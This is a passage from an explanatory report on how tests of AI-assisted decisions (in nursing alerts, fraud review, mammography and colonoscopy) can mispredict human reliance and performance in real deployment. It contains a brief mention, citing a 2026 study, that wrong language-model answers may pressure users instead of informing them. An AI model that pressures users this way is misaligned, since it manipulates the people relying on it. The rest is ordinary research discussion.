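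Physical realism matters most when a physical cue is part of the task. Alexander and colleagues conjecture that people need physical fidelity when learning to aim and fire a weapon, but functional fidelity when learning to decide whether to fire it. The motion results fit this conjecture. Motion helped pilots control a helicopter or react to a gust, where they may feel a movement before they see it, but it did little for planned manoeuvres in a stable aeroplane.

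Visual detail may matter more than movement. Walker, in *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training*, found that a motion seat made no significant difference to pilots' performance in 13 of 18 comparisons, made it worse in four and improved it in one. Pilots with a more realistic view did better on some aspects of every manoeuvre. In a task like reading a mammogram, physical and functional fidelity overlap, because a sharper image looks more real and also contains more of the information the radiologist needs.

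Experienced people may need more realism than beginners, though the evidence conflicts. Novices can find a fully realistic cockpit distracting because they have not yet learned which cues matter. Doozandeh and Hedayati examined 57 experiments, with 1,481 participants, on training people to find faults in electronic and mechanical systems. Overall, more realistic simulators led to better transfer, which counts against the critics' strongest claims. When they separated trainees by prior skill, the relationship was statistically significant only for the most skilled. That result is based on eight experiments from three publications, and five of the eight come from one 1982 article. In the meta-analysis on motion, by contrast, experienced pilots did not benefit from the added realism.

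Part of the conflict may come from mixing up training and assessment. Stewart and colleagues argue that experts need high fidelity because they mostly use simulators to refresh their skills and show that they still have them. An international working group on simulator standards similarly agreed that pilots should take their check rides, the periodic tests of whether they are still fit to fly, in the most advanced devices. Most of the motion experiments measured learning, so they provide little evidence about whether the group was right.

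Realism can also change how seriously people take the exercise. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe a "simulator mind set" in which pilots are too relaxed or do things that would be unacceptable in a real aircraft. This is a serious problem for a test because people may behave differently from how they would at work. A nurse might ignore an alert because no patient can die, or check every detail because it is an exercise.

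Physical realism is only one way to produce stress and engagement. In one experiment that Alexander and colleagues report, researchers showed some participants a film of an intense infantry battle and others a calm video as part of training with a game. The battle film added stress without changing the game, and those who saw it scored higher on measures of mission success.

### Recent positions

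Medical educators now tend to ask what a simulation is for before deciding how realistic to make it. Pico (2026) argues in *From Realism to Learner Engagement* that "high fidelity" should mean that the simulation matches its learning goals well. A class on treating a collapsing patient needs a mannequin whose vital signs respond to treatment, but a class on telling a family about a death needs good actors. Pico accepts that the question is still open, and that realistic simulation may prepare people better for team emergencies and strong emotions.

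Pico also gives the example of a laboratory result that arrives after 2 minutes in an exercise when it would take 20 in a hospital, which teaches participants to make decisions that may be wrong in practice. The same shortcut would make test results misleading, since nobody in the exercise has to decide what to do while waiting. Delaying the result by a realistic amount would correct this error, but making the room more lifelike would not.

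During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Railroad Administration granted waivers that let US rail companies replace in-person refresher training on brake systems with simple web-based simulators. The waivers cover both the training and its test. *Web-based Simulator Training and Skill Transfer* (Kourtellis, Staes and Bruzek, 2025), a review for the agency, found that such simulators can teach basic skills and help people remember them for several months, and that the quality and consistency of training may matter more than fidelity. More realistic simulators may have an advantage soon after training, but people who trained on either kind can forget a lot over time. The review was about learning, so it gives little support for using the same simulators to decide who is competent to work on a train's brakes.

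### Teaching is not the same as predicting

Nearly all the research above measures whether people learn, but a hospital trying out a warning system wants to know how its nurses will behave when they use it at work. A simulator can be good for training people and bad for predicting their behaviour, or the reverse.

Students learned very little from the B-52 trainer with its original schedule, but those who did better in it also did better at refuelling the real aircraft. This small piece of evidence suggests that the trainer was a good test. The air force would have missed that if it had judged the trainer only by how much students learned.

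Better training can make a simulator less useful as a test. Under the new schedule, every student practised until he met the same standard, so the final scores no longer separated strong students from weak ones. An instructor could still have compared students by the number of sessions each needed. The Space Fortress experiment showed that playing the game improved the cadets' flying on average, but the best players could still have been mediocre pilots.

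The critics' main conclusion therefore doesn't automatically apply to tests, because a feature that adds nothing to learning can still change a test score. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues summarise a series of experiments for the FAA. In the first, airline captains tried to abort a take-off after an engine failure. In their first evaluation, captains with simulator motion kept the aircraft straighter than those without it, but the difference disappeared once both groups had motion. A test without motion would have underestimated how well the captains performed with it, even though training with motion had no lasting benefit on this task. The missing sideways motion in Blaauw's driving simulator similarly distorted lane control.

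Few researchers have directly compared how pilots behave in a simulator and in an aircraft. A group at Delft University of Technology did so with a small jet and its simulator, and found only slight differences in how pilots handled the controls, whatever the simulator's motion setting. But only one of the pilots who flew the aircraft also flew the simulator, and the researchers thought the tasks might have been too easy for motion to matter.

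### Evidence from personnel selection

Employers have tested the predictive value of simulations much more directly. They give applicants an exercise, hire some, and later compare the exercise scores with ratings of job performance. The correlation between the two measures rank validity for people.

The exercises vary widely in fidelity. In a situational judgement test, applicants read or watch a description of a situation at work and choose among possible responses. In an assessment centre, they act out parts of the job while assessors watch. A work sample has them do a piece of the job itself. Hudson's *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection*, a recruitment company's summary of a large meta-analysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues, gives these average correlations with job performance:

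| Exercise | Correlation with job performance | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.33 | 11% |
| Assessment centre | 0.29 | 8% |
| Situational judgement test | 0.26 | 7% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. More realistic exercises predict performance a little better, but all three leave most of the variation unexplained. The averages also come from different jobs and applicants, so fidelity may not be the reason for the differences.

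Lievens and Patterson (2011), in *The validity and incremental validity of knowledge tests, low-fidelity simulations*, avoided that problem by comparing the methods on the same people. They followed 196 doctors who had applied for advanced training and taken a knowledge test, a situational judgement test and an assessment centre. All three predicted job performance, and adding the assessment centre improved the prediction made from the other two.

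The improvement was modest, at a few percentage points of variance according to *Can we get away with using lo-fi assessment to recruit advanced positions?* (2011), a blog post about the study. For example, a written test that correlates 0.40 with performance explains 16% of the variance. An exercise that adds three points would raise the combined correlation to √0.19, or about 0.44. The gain mostly concerned qualities such as empathy, which may justify the cost when an employer is choosing family doctors.

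Low-fidelity tests can also predict performance years later. Lievens and Sackett (2012), in *The Validity of Interpersonal Skills Assessment Via Situational Judgment Tests*, followed 723 medical students who had taken a video-based test of interpersonal skills at admission. Their scores predicted how well they did as interns seven years after admission and in their jobs nine years after.

The selection research, which tries to predict who will do well, broadly agrees with the training research that physical realism helps somewhat and that a cheap exercise provides most of the benefit if it poses the right problem. But realism may not make up for recording the wrong things, as with Groeger and Murphy's full-sized driving simulator.

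This offers some reassurance to a hospital that wants to know which nurses need more training. It is much weaker evidence of how many patients the team will miss, because predicting that requires absolute validity. Selection research also rarely helps in choosing between two systems, because employers compare applicants who all face the same exercise. In the invented example of the three warning systems, a one-hour test in a mock ward with perfect beds and real monitors would have overrated system A, just as a test on a laptop would.

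## What a test of AI-assisted decisions has to reproduce

A simulated test of an AI-assisted decision has high functional fidelity if the AI makes the kinds of mistakes it would make in deployment, and people have the same information, options, time and chances to learn from the results as they would there. Most experiments on reliance change at least one of these to keep the task manageable.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, about 45% gave participants tasks that did not match their expertise, and seven simulated the AI. These experiments are probably more careful than most, because the review included only peer-reviewed studies that measured what people did with the advice, not just how much they trusted it.

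### When a simpler task changes the result

Researchers who study AI explanations often replace the real decision with a proxy task that is easier to set up or score. A common one is to ask people to predict what the AI will decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this task with the real decision. Crowd workers saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each. In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

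The explanation was either a set of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The two tasks gave different answers about which was better:

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

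A designer relying on the proxy task would have concluded that the explanations were equally good at helping people deal with the AI's errors. Going by the preferences of the people who judged the meals would have been worse, because most preferred the ingredient lists, which left them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

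They think the results differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it when judging a meal. A third, much smaller study fits this account. Eleven people judged the meals while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them think harder about the explanations. If so, the common practice of asking people to think aloud while they test software could make nurses trying out a warning system look more careful than they will be on the ward.

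Two experiments on payment fraud come closer to real work. In one, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real online payments that were hard for a deployed model to classify. The analysts first saw only the data on each payment, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an automatic explanation of the score. Half the payments were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or decline each one.

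In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts but made it more like their job. They used the actual share of fraud, 15%, and let the analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague.

| The analysts saw | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Time, 50% fraud | Time, 15% fraud |
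|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62% | 77% | 60 s | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 45 s | 51 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 43–50 s | 58–67 s |

In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, the score made the analysts less accurate. The explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, but that improvement was not statistically reliable. In the more realistic version, the score made the analysts more accurate, and the explanations only slowed them down. Explanations built from randomly chosen features did about as well as real ones.

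The different share of fraud explains only part of this. Jesus and colleagues also reported how often the analysts caught fraud and how often they blocked honest payments. Applying those rates to a sample with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of about 77% with the data alone, which matches the later experiment. With the score, it gives about 72%, but the analysts reached 82%. Either they used the score differently in the new set-up, or chance played a part. The original drop from 62% to 51% was based on 200 payments per condition and would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

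The choice of measure also affected the conclusion. Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated the share of possible revenue the merchant would lose through wrong decisions, counting a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and a blocked honest payment as a loss of 0.8 times its value. On this measure the score hardly helped, reducing the loss from 9.5% to 8.9%, because it mainly prevented blocked honest payments, the cheaper error.

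Together, the two experiments show that a test's set-up can change its conclusion. Neither measured the analysts on live payments, so they don't show that the more realistic version correctly predicts behaviour in deployment.

### The features that matter

Six features of the real decision seem most likely to affect how much people rely on the AI. For each feature, the table gives a common shortcut that tests take and the direction in which that shortcut would usually distort the result.

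| Feature | Common shortcut | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's pattern of errors | Scripted errors that are easy to spot | Over-reliance looks too low |
| What the person knows and the AI does not | Both get the same written case | Over-reliance looks too high |
| Expertise | Crowd workers or students | Over-reliance looks too high |
| Time pressure and competing tasks | One case at a time, without hurry | Wrong advice looks less harmful |
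| Power to override | Accept or reject only | Errors look too common, and extra work stays hidden |
| Feedback on outcomes | The right answer after every case | People seem to learn too quickly when to trust the AI |

Different shortcuts in a test can push its result in opposite directions, so their errors may partly cancel out and the result may be right by accident.

### The AI's errors

The simulated AI in the meal experiment made some errors that anyone could see, such as mistaking apples and beets for avocados and bacon. A nurse can't spot an error in a risk score as easily. A test in which the AI makes obvious errors will therefore overstate how well people will catch mistakes in deployment.

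Scripted errors could also be harder to catch than real ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) raises the possibility that language models argue differently when they are wrong, for example by pressuring the user instead of giving information. If so, researchers who write wrong answers in the same style as right ones remove a clue that real users would have.

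Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, have studied how much the quality of the AI's output matters. Their method, Joint Activity Testing, has people and AI work together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reports the results for each group separately. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They worked with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both. They rated how concerned they were about each patient on a scale up to 10.

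AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most correct AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.

These percentages measure how much participants' concern changed with AI, relative to how well they distinguished emergencies from other cases without it. They are not shares of patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would close it, so the nurses could no longer tell the two groups apart. A 120% decline would make them slightly more concerned about the patients who were not in danger.

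The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, but nurses who saw its misleading predictions in those cases often adopted them. Separate tests of the nurses and the AI would therefore have suggested that the team would perform much better than it did.

AI Frontiers says that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict the effects in real use. The study does not establish this, because the researchers did not compare its results with how nurses behave at work. It provides strong evidence that misleading predictions can overturn nurses' judgement in a test, but the size of the effect in deployment remains unknown. The test measured nurses' concern rather than their actions, and a nurse who feels too little concern may still check the patient on the next round. The effect in deployment also depends on how often misleading predictions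 occur, which is a separate problem.

### What the person knows

Participants in the Ohio State study worked from a screen of demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The study probably overstates how badly a wrong prediction would mislead ward nurses, because they can also look at the patient. It may be more accurate for remote teams, which work mainly from the record.

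Written cases can also overstate how well nurses perform without the AI, because the writer has already collected the relevant facts, including some that a nurse at work would have to notice or think to ask about. When this happens, the AI has less room to improve their decisions, and the test may understate its benefit.

Expertise seems to make people rely less on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The more experienced experts relied on the AI less. The paper also cites a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed with them. Tests with students or crowd workers will therefore tend to overstate how often professionals follow wrong advice.

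The Ohio State researchers are less optimistic about experts, writing in AI Frontiers that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Their study is weak evidence on this point because only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses. Experience may help only when it includes the kind of case the AI gets wrong.

### Time and competing tasks

The pathology experts judged half of the images under a time limit. Experts gave up an initially correct estimate because of wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. A test that only counted right and wrong answers would not have shown this increase.

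Researchers often measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the expert has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. People generally move about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and more influence when time was short.

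In earlier experiments, time pressure made people rely more on automation in some tasks and less in others, possibly because accepting the advice is quicker than ignoring it in only some tasks. Unless a hospital knows which is quicker for its nurses, it cannot tell whether a test without time pressure will show more or less reliance than real use.

The fraud analysts also had more time than usual. One said the experiment was much less stressful than real reviews because there were fewer payments to get through. At least some of them checked the explanations against the payment data, which they might not have done at work. The experiment may therefore have overstated how much explanations slow analysts down.

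The order of events can matter as much as the time available. In 20 of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, people made their own decision, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their decision, which lets researchers count how often people change their minds. But many deployed systems show their output first, as when an alert sends a nurse to a patient. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people performed best when they had to decide before seeing the recommendation. A test that makes people decide first may therefore understate over-reliance on a system that shows its output first.

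### The power to override

A nurse who doubts an alert can call a colleague, repeat a measurement or check the patient again after ten minutes. Tests often let participants only accept or reject the advice, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that few researchers have studied people who can contest or change the advice. Participants who are unsure must then guess, so the test will show more errors than the team would make at work. It will also miss the time colleagues spend resolving doubtful cases.

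In the fraud experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that each escalation took ten extra minutes and led to the right decision. Analysts escalated 2.2% of payments with the model's score and 5.9% without it. This reduction accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment on average, so a test without an escalation button would have missed most of the benefit.

In some workplaces, overriding the AI is harder than it is in a test. If a nurse must write a justification for dismissing an alert, but a test participant can dismiss it with one click, the test will overstate how often nurses overrule the AI. It will therefore underestimate over-reliance and overestimate under-reliance.

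### Feedback on outcomes

People can learn quickly how far to trust an AI if somebody tells them the right answer. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants got this feedback and, after only a few rounds, adjusted how much they relied on a language model to match its accuracy. The researchers predicted that people would adjust less without feedback. They point out that the results of financial or dietary advice often come late, and some questions, such as those about personal relationships, may never have a clear answer.

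Feedback on a ward can be misleading as well as slow. When a nurse acts on a correct alert and treatment prevents the patient from deteriorating, the alert can look like a false alarm. Nurses would therefore learn more about the software from a test that reveals the right answer after each case than from working on the ward.

Leaving out feedback can distort results in the other direction. At work, the fraud analysts regularly heard how they were doing and which payments they had misjudged, but they got no feedback in the experiment. With feedback, they might have learned to use the explanations better, so the experiment may have understated the explanations' long-term value.

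### The case for simple tests

Besides costing more, realistic tests can be harder to interpret. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the share of fraud, the available options and several other things at once, so nobody can tell which change altered the effect of the score. Both fraud experiments also presented the conditions in a fixed order, and with only three analysts it is hard to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice.

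A realistic mix of cases can also include too few of the rare ones to detect an effect. With 15% fraud, each condition of 500 payments contained about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% when they also saw one type of explanation. A drop of 11 percentage points would matter to a merchant, but the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points. With 250 frauds in each condition, as in a balanced sample, the margin would have been about 9 points, small enough to distinguish a real 11-point drop from chance.

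Simulating the AI lets researchers control when it errs. The AI made six errors, at the same points in the series, for everyone who judged meals with its help. Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments are expensive and may slow research, and they want cheaper tests that still predict what happens in deployment.

These are good reasons to use simple tests to find causes, but a cause found in one may have little effect at work if the test removed a choice people normally have. For example, a test in which people must predict the AI's answer shows how an explanation affects people who have to study it, but a busy nurse may never look at the explanation.

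Researchers can combine the two approaches by starting with a simple test and adding back one real-world feature at a time. If Amarasinghe and colleagues had first added only the escalation button and then changed the share of fraud, they could have seen whether either change altered the effect of the score. But each step would have required hundreds more decisions from the same three analysts, the only ones available.

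## Rare cases and long use

Researchers can add a time limit or an escalation button to a test fairly easily, but rare cases and long use are much harder to include. At work, nurses and radiologists mostly see patients without the condition they are looking for, and staff keep using the same software for months or years after a test would have ended.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

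Prevalence is the share of cases in which the target condition is present. In North American breast screening, about three or four women per thousand have cancer. Wolfe (2016) explains in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that researchers usually test radiologists on enriched test sets, which contain far more positive cases than ordinary work, because it is impractical to ask experts to read thousands of cases for an experiment. At 1% prevalence, a test with 50 cancers would need 5,000 mammograms, which would take a radiologist 150 hours at a rate of 100 every three hours.

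Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, had radiologists read the same mammograms at high and low prevalence. They chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names, and added them to the ordinary screening work of a large academic hospital over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Each case went to one radiologist, and the added cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

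Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session of about three hours. The images came with marks from computer-aided detection, software that highlights suspicious areas, so these were simple human-AI teams.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

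The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false positives was not. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were all visible to at least some laboratory readers. All six readers found seven of them, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The pattern was the same when Evans and colleagues counted only the clinical readings by the six radiologists who took part in both phases.

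Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their answers would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. This is fair, but it does not rule out other differences, such as interruptions in the clinic. Radiologists also do not always do better in the laboratory. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that they did better in the clinic on the same mammograms.

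A cleaner experiment would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice immediately if researchers added enough cancer cases to raise the prevalence in a clinic to even 10%.

### Ability and caution

Radiologists who miss more cancers may have become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each mammogram gives the radiologist some level of suspicion. Mammograms with cancer raise more suspicion on average than normal ones, but the two groups overlap. The radiologist reports every case where suspicion is above a threshold.

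The theory describes performance with two numbers. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who is guessing. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. A positive *c* means that the person is reluctant to report a cancer, and a negative *c* means that the person reports one readily. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of cancers reported) and the false-positive rate:

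*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-positive rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-positive rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Doctors use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the hit rate itself.

In the laboratory, the radiologists found 88% of the cancers (*z* = 1.18) and wrongly reported 27% of the normal mammograms (*z* = −0.61). In the clinic, the rates were 70% (*z* = 0.52) and 20% (*z* = −0.84).

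| | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1.79 | −0.28 |
| Clinic | 1.37 | +0.16 |

These figures suggest that in the clinic the radiologists were more cautious about reporting cancer and also somewhat worse at recognising it. If only their caution had changed, with *d′* staying at 1.79, they would have missed about 23% of the cancers. Greater caution would then account for roughly 11 percentage points of the 18-point rise in the miss rate.

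The evidence is stronger for the change in caution than for the change in ability. With only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, the 95% confidence interval for the clinical *d′* is about 0.8 to 1.9, which includes the laboratory *d′*. The interval for the clinical *c* is about −0.1 to 0.4, which excludes the laboratory *c*. The clinical figures also pool single readings from 14 radiologists. If some of them were much more cautious than others, the pooled *d′* would be lower than that of a typical radiologist in the group.

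Laboratory experiments also suggest that prevalence mainly affects how cautious radiologists are. According to Evans and colleagues, David Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory in 2003 and found that it did not change the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. When Gur's team re-analysed the data in 2008, they found that prevalence had changed the radiologists' confidence ratings, which is what a shift in the threshold would produce. In a different experiment, reported in Health Imaging's *Radiology*, researchers gave radiologists different expectations about how many abnormalities a set of 30 chest X-rays contained, and this did not significantly change the area either.

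*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People were much more cautious about reporting a target when targets were rare (*g* = −1.80 for the criterion), but their sensitivity (*d′*) did not reliably change (*g* = 0.13, with an interval that includes zero). Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The average shift in caution may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

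Some studies do find a loss of ability. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe the evidence as conflicting and interpret the mammogram data of Evans and colleagues as a sign that low prevalence reduces *d′*. This may be because people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, so they make fewer eye movements and may never look at the target.

The choice of measure matters when planning a test, because an enriched test could give the right area under the ROC curve and still badly underestimate how many cancers the team will miss in the clinic. The area does not depend on where people set their threshold, but the number of missed cancers does.

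### Why there is no simple correction

A standard factor for converting the miss rate in an enriched test to the miss rate in practice would be useful to hospitals. The effect of prevalence on miss rates is sometimes very regular. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an early laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

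But the size of the effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards caution in experiments where people learned after every case whether they were right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the shift can be smaller or reverse. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes cases in which people become more willing to report a target as it becomes rarer. Radiologists and nurses get some feedback at work, but it is often late and incomplete, so neither kind of experiment matches their situation.

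Chen and Howe tried to remove the effect in people who were not radiologists. They added images with targets, raising the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. With stimuli made to look like tumours, participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their *d′* stayed about the same. The extra targets made people readier to report something without making them clearly better at recognising it. An enriched test set probably does much the same to radiologists.

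### What rarity does to an alert

Rarity also changes how often the AI's alerts are correct, even if the software works exactly as it did in the test. Suppose a warning system flags 90% of the patients who will deteriorate and gives no alert for 90% of those who won't. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients.

| | Test, 50% deteriorate | Ward, 1% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 10 |
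| Correct alerts | 450 | 9 |
| False alerts | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 90% | 8% |
| Deteriorating patients without an alert | 50 | 1 |

Nine in ten of the AI's alerts are correct in the test, but only one in twelve is correct on the ward. Its overall accuracy is 90% in both settings, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would not see the difference.

A nurse who learned in the test to act on every alert would soon find that most alerts on the ward are false. Suppose that nurses act on 95% of correct alerts in the test but only 50% on the ward. If they rely entirely on the alerts, they will respond to about 86% of deteriorating patients in the test (0.9 × 0.95) and 45% on the ward (0.9 × 0.5). A hospital that knows the prevalence can work out the number of false alerts in advance, but not how nurses will respond to them, because participants in the test never experienced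 so many.

In Kunar's experiments, students with no training in radiology looked for cancers in mammograms with a computer aid that was often wrong. Each condition used 1,000 mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. The researcher had pasted the cancers into normal images, and a red box served as the software's mark. The box marked the cancer in 60 of the 100 images with cancer and the wrong place in 20, while the other 20 had no box. A quarter of the normal images also had a box, so about one box in five was correct.

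In the first experiment, the boxes appeared either automatically with the image or only if the student asked for them after giving an initial answer.

| | Boxes shown automatically | Boxes on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

Students asked for the boxes in only 34% of cases, which largely explains why they missed more cancers in that condition. In both conditions they missed the fewest cancers when the box was correct and the most when there was no box. Kunar's interpretation is that people come to rely too much on the software and search less well when it fails. In a second experiment, students always saw the boxes, but only after answering on their own. They missed fewer cancers than with automatic boxes and raised no more false alarms.

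Incorrect marks seem to do more harm when targets are rare. Kunar describes earlier experiments in which people searched for a letter T among Ls, and an incorrect mark did more damage when Ts were rare. A test on a set enriched with targets may therefore understate both over-reliance and the miss rate.

These results are only a rough guide to what radiologists would do. The students had brief training, and a prevalence of 10% is still far higher than in screening. Long experiments with untrained people can also produce unusable data. In the first experiment, Kunar excluded one student who usually answered in under a fifth of a second, then discarded 14% of the remaining data because the answers came implausibly fast or too late.

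### Complacency and alert fatigue

Complacency means checking a reliable system less than its errors warrant. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not remove it, and that it arises when other tasks compete for people's attention. A test that gives people one task at a time is therefore unlikely to reveal it.

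A short test also contains too many AI errors. In the example above, the software misses one patient in 20 during the test, so a nurse who reviews 40 cases will see about two misses and has good reason to stay alert. On the ward, it misses one patient in 1,000 on any given shift. A nurse who looks after five patients per shift will therefore meet a missed patient about once in 200 shifts, or roughly once a year. To observe how nurses handle 50 missed patients under realistic conditions, researchers would have to follow about 50,000 patient-shifts.

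Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts because so many are false. A ward with 30 patients would get about three false alerts per shift and one correct alert every four shifts. False alarms can also be tiring in themselves. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note that false marks on the screen could be exhausting and that the software's sound signal disturbed some of the doctors.

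A nurse can be complacent and suffer from alert fatigue at the same time. The nurse may trust the software too much when it gives no alert, because it is then nearly always right, and too little when it does give one, because most alerts are false. Either habit leads to more missed patients, so a test too short for both to develop will make the team look safer than it is.

A system's novelty can also distort a short test. Staff may pay unusual attention to new software, or distrust it until they have seen it work. Judges in Kentucky, for example, gradually returned to their old habits after the state required them to consider risk scores. People could also get better at using an AI over time if they learn which errors to expect from it.

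### Loss of skill

Long use of an AI system may also change how well people work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

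In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that adopted an AI system in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before adoption with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

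| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before adoption | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after adoption | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after adoption | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

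The study was observational, however, and other changes may have contributed to the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The patients may therefore have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and the doctors may have been busier. Some of the decline at the centres with the highest initial rates may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period.

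*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect detection. It is also unclear how much the change mattered to patients, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination was almost identical in the two periods.

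Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have been making less effort rather than losing skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Doctors could recover from a drop in effort much faster than from a loss of knowledge.

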